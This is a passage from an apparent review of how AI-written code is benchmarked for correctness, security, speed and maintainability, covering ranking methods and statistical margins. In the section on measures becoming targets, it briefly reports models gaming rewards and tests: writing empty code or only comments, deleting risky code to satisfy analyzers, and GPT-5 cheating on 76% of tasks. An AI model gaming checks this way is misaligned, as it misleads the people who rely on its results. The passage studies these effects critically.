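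GSO and SWE-fficiency give an agent no credit for a patch that breaks the project. DeepSWE pass rates range from 10% to 77% across the thirteen models, so agents that often break things will score badly on all three benchmarks. The correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 show that stronger agents succeed more often at speeding up a project, but not that their working patches are faster. Mercury also gives failed programs no credit, but its tasks are easy enough that this barely separates the models.

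The correct-and-secure rate has the same problem. If exactly half of every model's working programs were secure, the rate would correlate perfectly with the pass rate on the same tasks, even though no model's working code would be more secure than another's. Models that pass more tests write safer code only if the share of their working programs that are secure also rises. That share does rise with the pass rate in Kadam's results for SusVibes, where agents add features to real Python projects.

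| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working but vulnerable | Share of working code that is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 56.5% | 38.1% | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 84.8% | 40.4% | 44.4% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 72.4% | 29.1% | 43.3% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.4% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 13% |

Working code from the strongest models is therefore more likely to be secure. Some of this advantage could come from memorization, because the security fixes for these projects are public and Endor Labs has found agents recalling them. The pattern also does not always hold among models with similar pass rates. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Kimi-K3 wrote the most working code, but a smaller share of that code was secure than for any other model.

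### When to trust the order

Comparing the thirteen models in Kadam's results in pairs shows how often the model that ranks higher on the contest problems ranks lower on another criterion. Of the 78 pairs, 29 are less than 10 percentage points apart on the contest problems.

| Criterion | Wrong order among the 29 close pairs | Wrong order among the other 49 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and secure, CWEval | 8 | 1 |
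| Correct and secure, BaxBench | 5 | 0 |
| Fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 4 | 0 |
| Faster code, EvalPerf | 16 | 22 |

When two models' pass rates on problems they haven't seen are far apart, the model with the higher rate is very likely to write safer code and draw fewer warnings per line. When the rates are close, choosing the model with the higher rate is still better than guessing, but it is wrong for 14% to 28% of pairs. For speed on small tasks, pass rates predict the better model about as well as chance. The 10-point boundary between close and far apart is only a convenient cutoff, and it assumes that the benchmark still separates the models. On a saturated benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, the leading models are all within 10 points of each other, and contamination can change their order.

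Even a correct ranking of models doesn't show how much vulnerable code each one writes. Correlation doesn't depend on the average level of each score, so if every model's correct-and-secure rate on SusVibes were halved, the correlation with the pass rate would still be 0.97 and the ranking would be the same.

The best model can also leave its users with more hidden weaknesses than the worst. On 100 SusVibes tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 would write about 38 programs that work but are vulnerable, and Gemma 4 26B about 25. Another 72 of Gemma's programs would fail their functional tests, but a developer would reject those. The ten strongest models all write working but vulnerable code on 38% to 44% of tasks. Among them, a higher pass rate mostly means more secure programs and fewer broken ones, with about the same number of working but vulnerable ones.

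## What happens to the other criteria when one is improved?

Developers often want a model's code to be safer, faster or cleaner than it is by default. They can ask for this in the prompt, feed an analyzer's warnings back to the model, generate several programs and keep the best, or train the model further. Few studies of these methods measure qualities other than the one they target, so a method can look successful while making the code worse in other ways.

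### Security methods that delete code

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) re-tested four methods for making models write secure code. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model on secure and vulnerable examples. CodeGuard+ changes how the model picks each token so that it favors secure code. PromSec scans a program for vulnerabilities, repairs it with a second model, has the language model write a new prompt from the repaired version, and repeats until the scan finds none.

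Most earlier evaluations checked security with CodeQL on one set of tasks and correctness on another, such as HumanEval. Dai and colleagues ran both checks on the same programs. They used two sets of more than 1,000 tasks each, one from BigCodeBench, which comes with unit tests, and one from SeCodePLT, for which a language model wrote the tests. For security, they combined the findings of three analyzers, CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit. CodeQL found almost nothing wrong with any of the code, even code from models without a security method, while Bearer and Bandit gave security scores about 25% lower.

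PromSec made GPT-3.5 Turbo's code on BigCodeBench more secure, but the share that was both correct and secure fell from 32.2% to 24.5%. A score that gives credit for passing some of the tests fell from 0.44 to 0.38. Dai and colleagues report that many of the methods cut the original model's performance by more than half. Almost no method raised the combined score on the SeCodePLT tasks, but GPT-4o solved fewer than 9% of them, which leaves little room to show a gain.

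Dai and colleagues read 183 of DeepSeek-Coder's programs to find out what had gone wrong. In each case, the model had written a working program without the method and a broken one with it, and the analyzers had passed the broken one. In 143 of them (78%), the method had simply removed the risky code. For PromSec, the figure was 58 out of 63. One task was to create a folder and fill it with files that each contain a random digit. The original program worked but let a user choose a folder that should be off limits. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote a function that created no folder and no files, so it was secure but useless, like program D in the shop example. Another eight outputs were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated many times.

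The methods also introduced weaknesses into some programs that had been secure, in about 4% of cases on BigCodeBench and 7% on SeCodePLT. The true number of insecure programs is probably higher, because each analyzer missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of the 44 SVEN programs that Dai and colleagues checked by hand. The study tested methods from 2023 and 2024 on mostly small models that are now old, so newer methods may do less damage.

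### Equal numbers of attempts

Some methods call the model several times per task, which gives them an advantage over a single attempt even if the method itself does nothing. Suppose a model's programs for some task have 0, 1, 2 or 3 analyzer warnings, each with the same probability. A single program has 1.5 warnings on average. The best of four programs has

(3/4)⁴ + (2/4)⁴ + (1/4)⁴ = 0.38

warnings on average, about a quarter as many, although the model is no better than before. A method that makes four calls should therefore have to beat 0.38 and not 1.5.

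The thirteen-model comparison in the previous section belongs to a larger experiment that makes this adjustment. It compared ten methods at equal budgets of 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls per task on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4. One method asks for quality in the prompt, another has the model plan first, a third has it criticize its own code, a fourth adds a reviewer, and a fifth supplies style guides and secure examples. Three more train the Gemma models further. In the analyzer loop, the model sees up to three warnings at a time and revises its program, and the revision replaces the old version only if it has fewer warnings and still passes the examples in the task description. Best-of-n samples several programs, discards any that fail those examples and keeps the one whose warnings are least serious.

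The table compares a single attempt with the analyzer loop and best-of-n, which each use four calls, on three of the models. Claude Opus 5.5 judged readability and maintainability from 1 to 5. The contest problems are the recent ones from the previous section.

| Model and method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's rating | HumanEval+ | New contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, single attempt | 21.4 | 4.30 | 96.4% | 69.8% |
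| Claude Opus 5.5, analyzer loop | 7.8 | 4.53 | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best of four | 15.3 | 4.73 | 98.1% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, single attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, analyzer loop | 10.2 | 3.94 | 86.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 94.0% | 29.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, single attempt | 29.2 | 3.55 | 81.3% | 21.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, analyzer loop | 11.3 | 3.75 | 84.9% | 22.7% |
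| gpt-oss-120b, best of four | 21.8 | 3.92 | 84.9% | 25.3% |

The analyzer loop removed 61% to 64% of the maintainability issues on all four models, while best-of-n removed 25% to 29%, so the loop's code had about half as many warnings left. Yet the judge rated the loop's code lower than best-of-n's on every model, by 0.17 to 0.54 points. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed on three of the four. Two people who rated a sample of the programs also scored the loop's code slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

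The results for security were similar. The analyzer loop cut the share of Opus 5.5's programs with a security warning from 43% to 14%, but on CWEval, which tests programs by attacking them, the share that were both correct and secure rose only from 75% to 80%. Best-of-n reached 78% on CWEval. The margin of error is about five points, so these results don't show which method is better.

The five methods that rely on prompts, self-criticism, a reviewer or supplied examples did no better. The experiment compared each with best-of-n on four measures that best-of-n doesn't use to choose programs: cognitive complexity, the judge's rating, CWEval and BaxBench. Across four models, this gave 16 comparisons per method, and best-of-n did at least as well in 13 to 16 of them. Differences within the margin of error counted as ties, and that margin was as high as 8.5 points on CWEval, so the experiment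 could have missed moderate gains.

With only one call, the analyzers found 4 to 7 more maintainability issues per 1,000 lines on all four models when the prompt included an added request for quality. The extra request mostly repeated the benchmarks' own prompts, which already ask for quality.

A broader test on Gemma 4 31B covered 66 published techniques. Only one beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the margin of error, and 22 did worse. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce about two wins. The results also depended on the measure. Of the 29 techniques that target security, 23 got fewer warnings than best-of-n from CyberSecEval's analyzer, but only six had a higher correct-and-secure rate on CWEval. All 22 techniques that target efficiency beat a single attempt on EffiBench, which uses clock time, but only nine improved the score on EvalPerf, which counts instructions.

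### Lost correctness, and whether it is real

With the analyzer loop, three of the four models solved fewer HumanEval+ tasks than they did in a single attempt. The drop was 5.1 points for the smaller Gemma model, 6.2 for Opus 5.5 and 9.9 for Gemma 4 31B. A revision can pass the few examples in the task description and still fail the hidden tests.

The losses didn't appear on the contest problems, where no method differed significantly from a single attempt on any model. One possible explanation is contamination: if a model has memorized a correct answer to a HumanEval task, any method that makes it revise the answer is likely to make it worse, which can't happen with a new problem. The other is that a model that already solves 96% of the tasks can lose far more points than it can gain. The results for gpt-oss-120b fit both explanations, since it started at 81% and all seven methods that don't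 involve training improved its score. The contest problems can't show which explanation is right because no model scores near the top on them, and small losses could fall within their margin of error of about six points.

One loss did carry over to newer tasks. On DeepSWE, where agents change whole projects, Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of the tasks in a single run and 66.2% with the analyzer loop. Planning, self-criticism and supplied examples each lowered its solve rate by about seven or eight percentage points. The tasks came out about a month after the end of the model's training data, so memorization is an unlikely cause. The other three models showed no significant change, but they solved fewer than 20% of the tasks to begin with.

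### Asking for one quality

The easiest way to target one criterion is to ask for it in the prompt. In COMPASS, asking for efficient code barely changed efficiency or correctness. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt asking for secure code on seven models and 185 Python tasks. The prompt told the models to check all inputs, avoid certain dangerous functions and keep internal details out of error messages.

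No model's correctness changed significantly, and the largest change was 2.7 points. But every model wrote longer and more complex programs. On the 120 tasks that all the models solved with and without the request, Claude Sonnet 5's programs grew from 18 to 36 lines on average, and their cyclomatic complexity rose from 5.2 to 7.4. GPT-4o's programs grew only from 16 to 19 lines. Analyzer warnings increased for some models and decreased for others.

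Siddeeq and colleagues conclude that asking for secure code makes its structure more complex, but they note that they ran no attacks and so can't tell whether the code became safer. Some of the extra complexity probably comes from the security checks themselves, because each check of an input adds a branch. Wu and colleagues did test with attacks, and a one-sentence request nearly doubled the rate at which GPT-5.6-Sol's code was both correct and secure. A benchmark that measures only complexity would count that improvement as a loss of maintainability.

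An earlier version of the CodeAssay study found a loss of correctness, with Gemini 2.5 Flash solving only 83.8% of the tasks when given the security prompt. But five of the seven models, including Gemini, were limited to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) per answer, which cut off some programs before they were complete. After Siddeeq and colleagues raised the limit to 16,384, Gemini solved 91.4% with the security prompt, the same as without it. A method that makes programs longer can therefore appear to reduce correctness only because the token limit is too low.

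Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, looked for trade-offs in larger projects. They had Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-4o fix 300 reported problems from SWE-bench Lite and kept the 17 that all three models solved. They then asked each model to rewrite its own working patches to improve maintainability, security, speed or memory use, one at a time. The prompts for maintainability and security included CodeQL's warnings.

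Many of the new patches no longer worked. Claude Sonnet 4 kept between 14 and 16 of its 17 patches working, depending on the request. GPT-4o kept ten when asked for speed, nine for maintainability, eight for memory and only two for security. But the study has no control group of patches rewritten without a quality goal. The 17 tasks were ones that every model had just solved, so some would probably have failed on any second try. Models also had less chance to correct themselves in the second round, and many patches failed because they were in the wrong format, not because the new code was wrong.

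The evidence on speed and memory is weaker still. On one task from the web framework Django, the tests took 38.8 seconds with GPT-4o's original patch, 14.1 seconds after a request for speed, 14.1 after one for lower memory use and 14.0 after one for maintainability. The requests can't explain the drop, because it was nearly the same for all three. The researchers ran the experiment on a laptop, which may have been busy during the first round.

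Memory use rose in all ten of GPT-4o's working patches after the request for speed, in one case from 21 to 177 megabytes. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off. However, all ten patches ended up between 168 and 223 megabytes even though the tasks were different, and only one speed patch from the other two models combined had a similar jump. A change in the test environment would explain this pattern at least as well.

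### Cleaning up code without changing what it does

Programmers often change code only to make it easier to work with, for example by adding documentation or simplifying a function. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-NFI*, tested coding agents on 188 such tasks from real Python projects. Each task has its own checks that the code still does what it did before. If the change passes them, 92 automatic rules measure the improvement. The rules cover documentation, error handling, use of libraries, style and program logic, and each task targets one of these areas. The score is

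improvement = (rules met after − rules met before) / number of rules in that area

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at preserving behavior, with 70.0% of its valid outputs passing the checks, compared with 64.8% for Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. But Claude Code produced more invalid outputs, so the two agents succeeded on similar shares of all attempts, 66% and 64%. About a third of attempts therefore failed, even though the agents were asked not to change the code's behavior. Some of these failures may be harmless, because Xue and colleagues confirmed only that the human programmers' versions pass the checks. Other valid versions might fail them.

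Three models had pass rates of 5% to 12% with the mini-SWE-agent harness and 59% to 67% with another harness, Aider, so the harness must account for most of the difference.

The improvement scores leave out every change that failed the checks. Among the changes that passed, the agents matched or beat the human average in several areas but not in program logic, where they scored between 0 and 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for people. This gap is small, since each of the 14 program logic rules is worth 7.1 points, and an average of 1.3 means that an agent met one additional rule in about every five or six tasks.

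The human average also comes from a biased sample. Xue and colleagues kept only the 3% of about 227,000 file changes that raised the rule score, and applied no such filter to the agents. The rules are also crude. One requires a cyclomatic complexity of 10 or less, so an agent gets credit for reducing a function's complexity from 11 to 10 but not from 30 to 12.

### When a measure becomes the target

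An analyzer's warnings can be a reasonable sign of poor code as long as nobody is trying to reduce them. Once a method aims at the warnings, a low count becomes much weaker evidence. This happens even when a method only selects among programs and never changes them. If a score and the true quality of programs both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, then keeping the program with the best score out of n gives

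average gain in score = d(n)

average gain in quality = r × d(n)

Both gains are in standard deviations, and d(n) is 1.03 for four programs and 1.77 for 16. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, keeping the best of four programs raises the score by 1.03 and quality by 0.51. The method improves the code, but the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

Methods that change the code can find changes that raise the score but lower quality, so the correlation seen in ordinary programs no longer applies. Deleting the risky part of a program is one such change, and it scores well because even an empty program has no warnings and a perfect Maintainability Index. When Yao and colleagues trained a model with only a quality score as the reward, it learned to write empty code or nothing but comments. People notice some of these problems. In a user study by Wadhwa and colleagues,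 reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied CodeQL.

Requiring the program to pass tests rules out empty code, but models can write code to fit the tests. Zhong and colleagues built a benchmark to detect this, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of its tasks. Models can also fit the tests without any intent to cheat. CodeAssay gives a model that fails the visible tests one chance to repair its program, then judges the result on separate hidden tests. GPT-4o mini's repairs made four programs pass the hidden tests but made three others fail them.

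The remedy is to score the improved code with a measure that the method never used, on the same programs and together with correctness. Code revised in response to an analyzer could be scored with exploit tests, code tuned for measured running time with instruction counts, and code judged by a language model with human review.

In the matched-budget experiment, the maintainability and security issues came from SonarQube, which includes the reports of Pylint, Bandit and Safety. The analyzer loop prompts the model to fix warnings from the same three tools, so the large drop in issues was nearly guaranteed. CWEval, BaxBench and the judges don't use those tools, so their results are better evidence about the loop.

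An independent test also loses some of its value when developers use it to choose a technique. If a developer tries 66 techniques and picks the one with the highest CWEval rate, that technique's lead will be partly luck. Confirming the lead would require a set of attacks that played no part in the choice.

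## How can several criteria be turned into one ranking?

Choosing a model requires a single decision, but correctness, speed and security are usually scored separately, and models rarely rank in the same order on all three. There are four common ways to turn the scores into a ranking. A gate counts only the programs that meet every requirement. A conditional score rates only the programs that pass the functional tests. A weighted average combines the scores into one. The fourth way is to publish all the scores and rank one model above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion.

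### Two models and 100 tasks

Suppose models A and B each write one program for the same 100 tasks, and researchers check every program for correctness, security and speed.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the functional tests | 10 | 30 |
| Works, but insecure and slow | 35 | 7 |
| Works and is secure, but slow | 25 | 14 |
| Works and is fast, but insecure | 10 | 7 |
| Works, secure and fast | 20 | 42 |

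A wins on pass rate, 90 to 70. B wins on the gate, 42 to 20.

A gate needs a pass mark for each criterion but no weights, and a program that slightly misses the time limit scores the same as one that crashes. The time limit doesn't decide the result here, because B would still win 56 to 45 if the limit were loose enough for every working program to meet it.

A gate also requires all the tests to run on the same programs. Suppose separate reports gave only totals, and A had 90 working programs, of which 45 were secure and 30 were fast. Anywhere from 0 to 30 programs could be both secure and fast. For B, with 70 working, 56 secure and 49 fast, the range is 35 to 49. These ranges don't overlap, so the totals are enough to rank B first. If two models were close enough for their ranges to overlap, the totals would not be enough to rank them.

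On conditional scores, B beats A on both criteria. Half of A's working programs are secure and a third are fast, compared with 80% and 70% for B. But these scores don't reflect A's 20 extra working programs. A model that solved only one task, with a secure and fast program, would score 100% on both criteria.

For a weighted average, take each criterion as a share of all 100 tasks. With equal weights, A gets (90 + 45 + 30) / 3 = 55 and B gets (70 + 56 + 49) / 3 = 58.3. If passing counts three times as much as each of the others, A gets 69 and B gets 63. To find where the order flips, let w be the weight on passing, with the other two criteria sharing the rest equally:

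A = 90w + 37.5(1 − w)

B = 70w + 52.5(1 − w)

The two tie when w = 3/7, or about 0.43, and A leads above that. If the average uses the conditional scores instead, the order flips at w = 5/8, so two people who agree on the weights can still disagree on the winner.

Weights determine how much a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another. With equal weights, a program earns a third of a point each for working, being secure and being fast. Three programs that work but are slow and insecure then score as much in total as one program with no faults, a trade few buyers would accept. Some benchmarks avoid this by combining weights with required criteria, as FrontierCode does with its blockers.

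The profile leaves A and B unranked, because A leads on passing and B on everything else.

### An index for program repair

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Shah and Sharma (2026) built a composite score for models that repair faulty programs. They gave four models 130 Java bugs, 40 from small exercises and 90 from open-source projects, and asked for one patch per bug. Three are versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The fourth, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion of them for each token.

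The index has four parts, each between 0 and 1. Correctness is the share of bugs whose patch passes the tests. The maintainability score for a patch is

exp(−0.15 × extra cyclomatic complexity compared with the official fix)

so a patch that is no more complex than the official fix scores 1, and one extra branch lowers the score to 0.86. Security uses the same formula with the number of extra warnings from a static analyzer. A patch that doesn't compile gets 0 on both. The last part is efficiency.

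| Model | Correctness | Maintainability | Security | "Efficiency" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.154 | 0.856 | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.308 | 0.897 | 0.923 | 0.480 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.400 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.240 |
| DeepSeek | 0.323 | 0.877 | 0.900 | 0.810 |

Shah and Sharma combined these using three sets of weights, which give correctness 25%, 50% or 20% and divide the rest equally among the other parts. Recomputing the index from the scores above gives their published values. The last column below is a new calculation that averages the first three parts and omits efficiency.

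| Model | Correctness 25% | Correctness 50% | Correctness 20% | Equal weights, no "efficiency" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.722 | 0.533 | 0.760 | 0.629 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.652 | 0.537 | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.605 | 0.537 | 0.619 | 0.727 |
| DeepSeek | 0.727 | 0.593 | 0.754 | 0.700 |

Qwen 3B repaired the fewest bugs, 20 of 130, but ranks first when correctness has a weight of 20%. Qwen 14B repaired the most, 52, but ranks last when the criteria have equal weight.

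The cause is the efficiency score, which is the number of tokens per second that the model generates on a laptop, divided by the fastest model's rate. It doesn't measure how fast the repaired programs run. The index therefore mixes three properties of the patch with one property of the model and the computer it runs on. Small models generate text faster, so the score mostly favors them. Without it, Qwen 14B comes first and Qwen 3B last under all three sets of weights.

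Generation speed matters, but a buyer would want to know how long each successful repair takes. If all patches are about equally long, multiplying speed by correctness gives the relative number of correct repairs per second. DeepSeek scores 0.26, Qwen 3B and Qwen 7B both score 0.15, and Qwen 14B scores 0.10. DeepSeek keeps its advantage on this measure, but Qwen 3B loses most of its advantage.

The maintainability and security scores have a different problem, because a patch that compiles earns them even if the bug is still there. A tool that returned every faulty program unchanged, as quickly as Qwen 3B, would score about 0 for correctness and about 1 on each of the other three criteria. This is because the faulty programs compile and are usually no more complex than the official fixes. The tool's index would be 0.75 with equal weights and 0.80 with correctness weighted at 20%, and it would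 beat all four models with either weighting. The security scores may only measure how many patches compiled. DeepSeek's 0.900 is exactly 117 of 130 and Qwen 7B's 0.923 is 120 of 130, which is what the formula would give if no patch added a warning.

### Hidden weights

How much each part of an index matters depends on the spread of its scores as well as its published weight. In the repair index, "efficiency" scores span 0.76 and maintainability scores only 0.04. With equal weights, the gap between the slowest and fastest models changes the index by 0.19 points, while the largest gap in maintainability changes it by 0.01.

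Rescaling changes how far apart the models' scores are. Shah and Sharma first used min-max scaling, which gives the slowest model 0 and the fastest 1 however close their speeds are. This put Qwen 3B first with equal weights, so they switched to dividing by the fastest model's speed. But that scale still depends on which models are included. Adding a fifth model twice as fast as Qwen 3B would halve the existing models' efficiency scores. With correctness weighted at 20%, DeepSeek would then lead Qwen 3B by 0.646 to 0.627, although neither model had changed.

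The choice of scale can matter within a single criterion. *DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores the speed of data-analysis code by its position between the fastest and slowest known solutions, as Mercury does, but uses the logarithms of the times because almost half of all correct programs scored above 0.95 on Mercury's scale. In its typical task, the slowest solution took 14.5 times as long as the fastest. For that task, a program that takes three times as long as the fastest would get 0.85 on Mercury's scale and 0.59 on the logarithmic one.

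The rules for counting violations can also change a ranking. Of the seven models in Siddeeq and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most style violations, at 44.5 and 42.2 per 100 lines. Over 98% of these were stray spaces, mostly on blank lines. Without them, the rates were 0.57 and 0.52, and the two models ranked fourth and third best. A composite score that included style would have ranked both models higher or lower depending on whether it counted stray spaces.

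When several parts of a score measure the same thing, that thing also gets extra weight. Ghalandarian and colleagues give equal weight to the five parts of their C# quality score, a design choice they say may not generalize. Two of those parts, complexity and nesting, both measure tangled structure, which therefore gets about 40% of the weight. Meaden and colleagues report the COMPASS composite score alongside its parts. The composite counts wrong answers twice, because a wrong program also fails the efficiency tests.

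### Voting on the ranking

A ranking can avoid scales altogether by using only the order of the models on each criterion. Model A then ranks above model B if it does better on most criteria, as in a majority vote. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HELM MMLU, which records several measurements for models answering exam questions in 57 subjects. HELM MMLU isn't a coding benchmark, but combining its measurements into one ranking poses the same problem.

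In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A majority vote among the three measurements therefore produces a cycle with no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched for combinations of three measurements that produced a cycle, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find but not that most rankings contain one.

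Averaging each model's rank across the criteria always gives an order, but the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. In one subject, world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, reversed their order. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude's rank on time. Adding a model caused reversals like this in 44 subjects. Ranking by average win rate gives the same order as ranking by average rank, so it has the same weakness. EvalPerf's default procedure, described in *SelfCodeAlign*, ranks models by win rates.

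In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some problem of this kind is unavoidable. With at least three models and two criteria, no method that uses only the orderings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- it works for any combination of orderings and always produces a consistent ranking;
- it ranks A above B whenever every criterion does;
- no single criterion always decides the result;
- the order of A and B depends only on how the criteria order those two.

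Majority voting can still give a consistent ranking, because real benchmarks don't produce every possible combination of orderings. It does so if the models can be arranged in a line such that each criterion ranks one model highest and, on either side of that model, ranks the others lower the further away they are. Gordienko and colleagues found that this condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measurements they checked. A benchmark's makers can test for it before they publish a ranking.

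Arrow's theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the scores themselves on a fixed scale. Adding model C to the list doesn't change the gate rate or the average of pass rates for model A or model B. But somebody must choose the scale and the weights.

### Ranking only the clear cases

When one model is at least as good as another on every criterion, it ranks at least as high under any set of weights, so the two can be compared without deciding how much speed or security matters. Rua and colleagues found a case close to this in PerfArena, where no model significantly beat GPT-6 Astra on time, energy or memory.

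One model can be ranked above another if it is at least as good on every criterion, but how often this happens depends on the criteria. Kadam compared thirteen models on five scores each. Leaving out speed, one model is at least as good as the other on every score in 65 of the 78 pairs. With speed included, this is true of 33 pairs.

Some of those 32 pairs are lost over negligible differences. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 70% of the contest problems and Gemma 4 31B solved 28%, and Opus is also well ahead on security and maintainability. But the rule can't rank Opus above Gemma, because its speed score is 78.06 and Gemma's is 78.11. The widest margin of error Kadam gives for EvalPerf is 3.5 points. If speed differences up to that size count as ties, the rule can rank 63 pairs. A profile is therefore useful only with a decision about which differences are large enough to count.

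### Comparing models on different tasks

Conditional scores measure each model only on the tasks it solved, so they compare models on different sets of tasks. No choice of weights will fix this problem, which appeared earlier in EffiBench's averages. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. A strong model solves them all, and its programs take 1.2 times as long as the reference solution on easy tasks and three times as long on hard ones. A weak model solves only the easy tasks, and its programs take 1.5 times as long as the reference solution. The strong model's average is 1.92 and the weak model's is 1.5, so the weak model appears faster although it is slower on every task that both solved.

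Gong and colleagues published three scores for each of 16 models on 1,000 tasks, which makes the effect easy to see.

| Model | Tasks solved | Speed score, solved tasks only | Speed score, failures count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.9% | 71.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.2% | 71.6 | 44.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.2% | 73.6 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 54.2 | 30.4 |

The unconditional score is the product of the other two. Kimi-K2.5 has the best conditional score of all 16 models, but it solved 267 fewer tasks than GPT-5.4. When Gong and colleagues compared models only on tasks they had all solved, GPT-5.4 led. DeepSeek-V3.2 has nearly the same unconditional score as Kimi-K2.5, since it solves more tasks but its code is slower.

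Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *EvoCodeBench*. They submitted models' solutions to 100 recent LeetCode problems and recorded the share of human submissions that each accepted program outran. In C++, DeepSeek-V3.2's programs beat 73.1% of human submissions on average and GPT-5.2's beat 71.9%, although DeepSeek had solved only 11 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved 90. Most of DeepSeek's failures were answers in an unusable format or programs that didn't compile, so the 11 problems it solved aren't necessarily the easiest, but 11 programs are too few for a reliable average.

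Comparing models only on tasks that they all solved, as with EffiBench's 210 shared problems, makes the comparison fairer. When Siddeeq and colleagues did this for code quality, no model was best on every measure. PerfArena similarly makes comparisons within one problem and language.

The tasks that every model solves tend to be the easier ones, so comparing models only on these doesn't show how fast or clean their code is on hard tasks. Each added model can also shrink the set, and one weak model can remove most of it. Comparing models in pairs, each on the tasks both solved, keeps more of the data. But the comparisons then use different tasks, so they can form a circle like the one in formal logic, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

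Published totals are sometimes enough to rule out a selection effect as the only explanation. Models A and B solved 90 and 70 of the same 100 tasks, so at least 60 tasks were solved by both. In the case most favourable to A, they share exactly 60, all 45 of A's secure programs are for shared tasks, and ten of B's 56 are not. B still has 46 secure programs on the shared tasks, one more than A. B also stays ahead if they share more than 60, so its higher share of secure code can't come only from having solved easier tasks.

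### How small a difference can a benchmark detect?

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of those it could have included, and a different sample would have given different scores. Researchers often estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. For a benchmark with 100 tasks, they draw 100 tasks from it at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between two models' scores. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences forms the 95% interval.

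The table gives approximate margins for A and B, assuming that each model's success on a task is independent of the other's.

| Measure | A | B | A's lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 90 | 70 | +20 | ±11 |
| Works and is secure | 45 | 56 | −11 | ±14 |
| Works and is fast | 30 | 49 | −19 | ±13 |
| Meets all three | 20 | 42 | −22 | ±12 |
| Average, equal weights | 55 | 58.3 | −3.3 | ±10 |
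| Average, weights 3:1:1 | 69 | 63 | +6 | ±10 |

The two averages rank different models first, but neither lead is larger than its margin of error. The choice of weights matters most when the models are nearly tied overall, which is also when 100 tasks are too few to tell them apart. The gate and the pass rate clearly rank the models in opposite orders, so testing more tasks would not make them agree.

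Models usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, and a paired comparison uses this. It takes the difference d between the two models' scores on each task and calculates

standard error = √(variance of d / number of tasks)

a formula that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends to more than two models. The 95% margin is about twice the standard error. If A solved every task that B solved, the margin on their 20-point difference in pass rate would shrink from 11 points to 8. If they overlapped as little as possible, it would grow to 12.

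When results are simply pass or fail, only tasks that one model passes and the other fails help show which is better. In the repair study, Qwen 14B repaired 52 bugs and DeepSeek 42. Shah and Sharma used McNemar's test, which calculates how often a fair coin would split these disagreements at least as unevenly. Their p-value of 0.0525 corresponds to 16 bugs that only Qwen repaired and 6 that only DeepSeek repaired. They describe the two models as comparable because the value is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. But a gap of eight percentage points with a p-value this close to the cutoff is poor evidence that the models are equal.

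Kadam's paired bootstrap margins, which show how small a difference each benchmark can detect, are 3.8 to 4.6 points on BaxBench (392 tasks), 4.5 to 6.7 on DeepSWE (113), 5.7 to 6.3 on recent contest problems (155) and 5.4 to 8.5 on CWEval (119). These margins are for two techniques used with the same model. They would probably be wider for two different models, which are likely to disagree on more tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol are within about three points of one another on both the contest problems and CWEval, so neither benchmark can rank them.

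The number of tasks needed to detect a real difference δ, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% cutoff, is roughly

n = 7.85 × D / δ²

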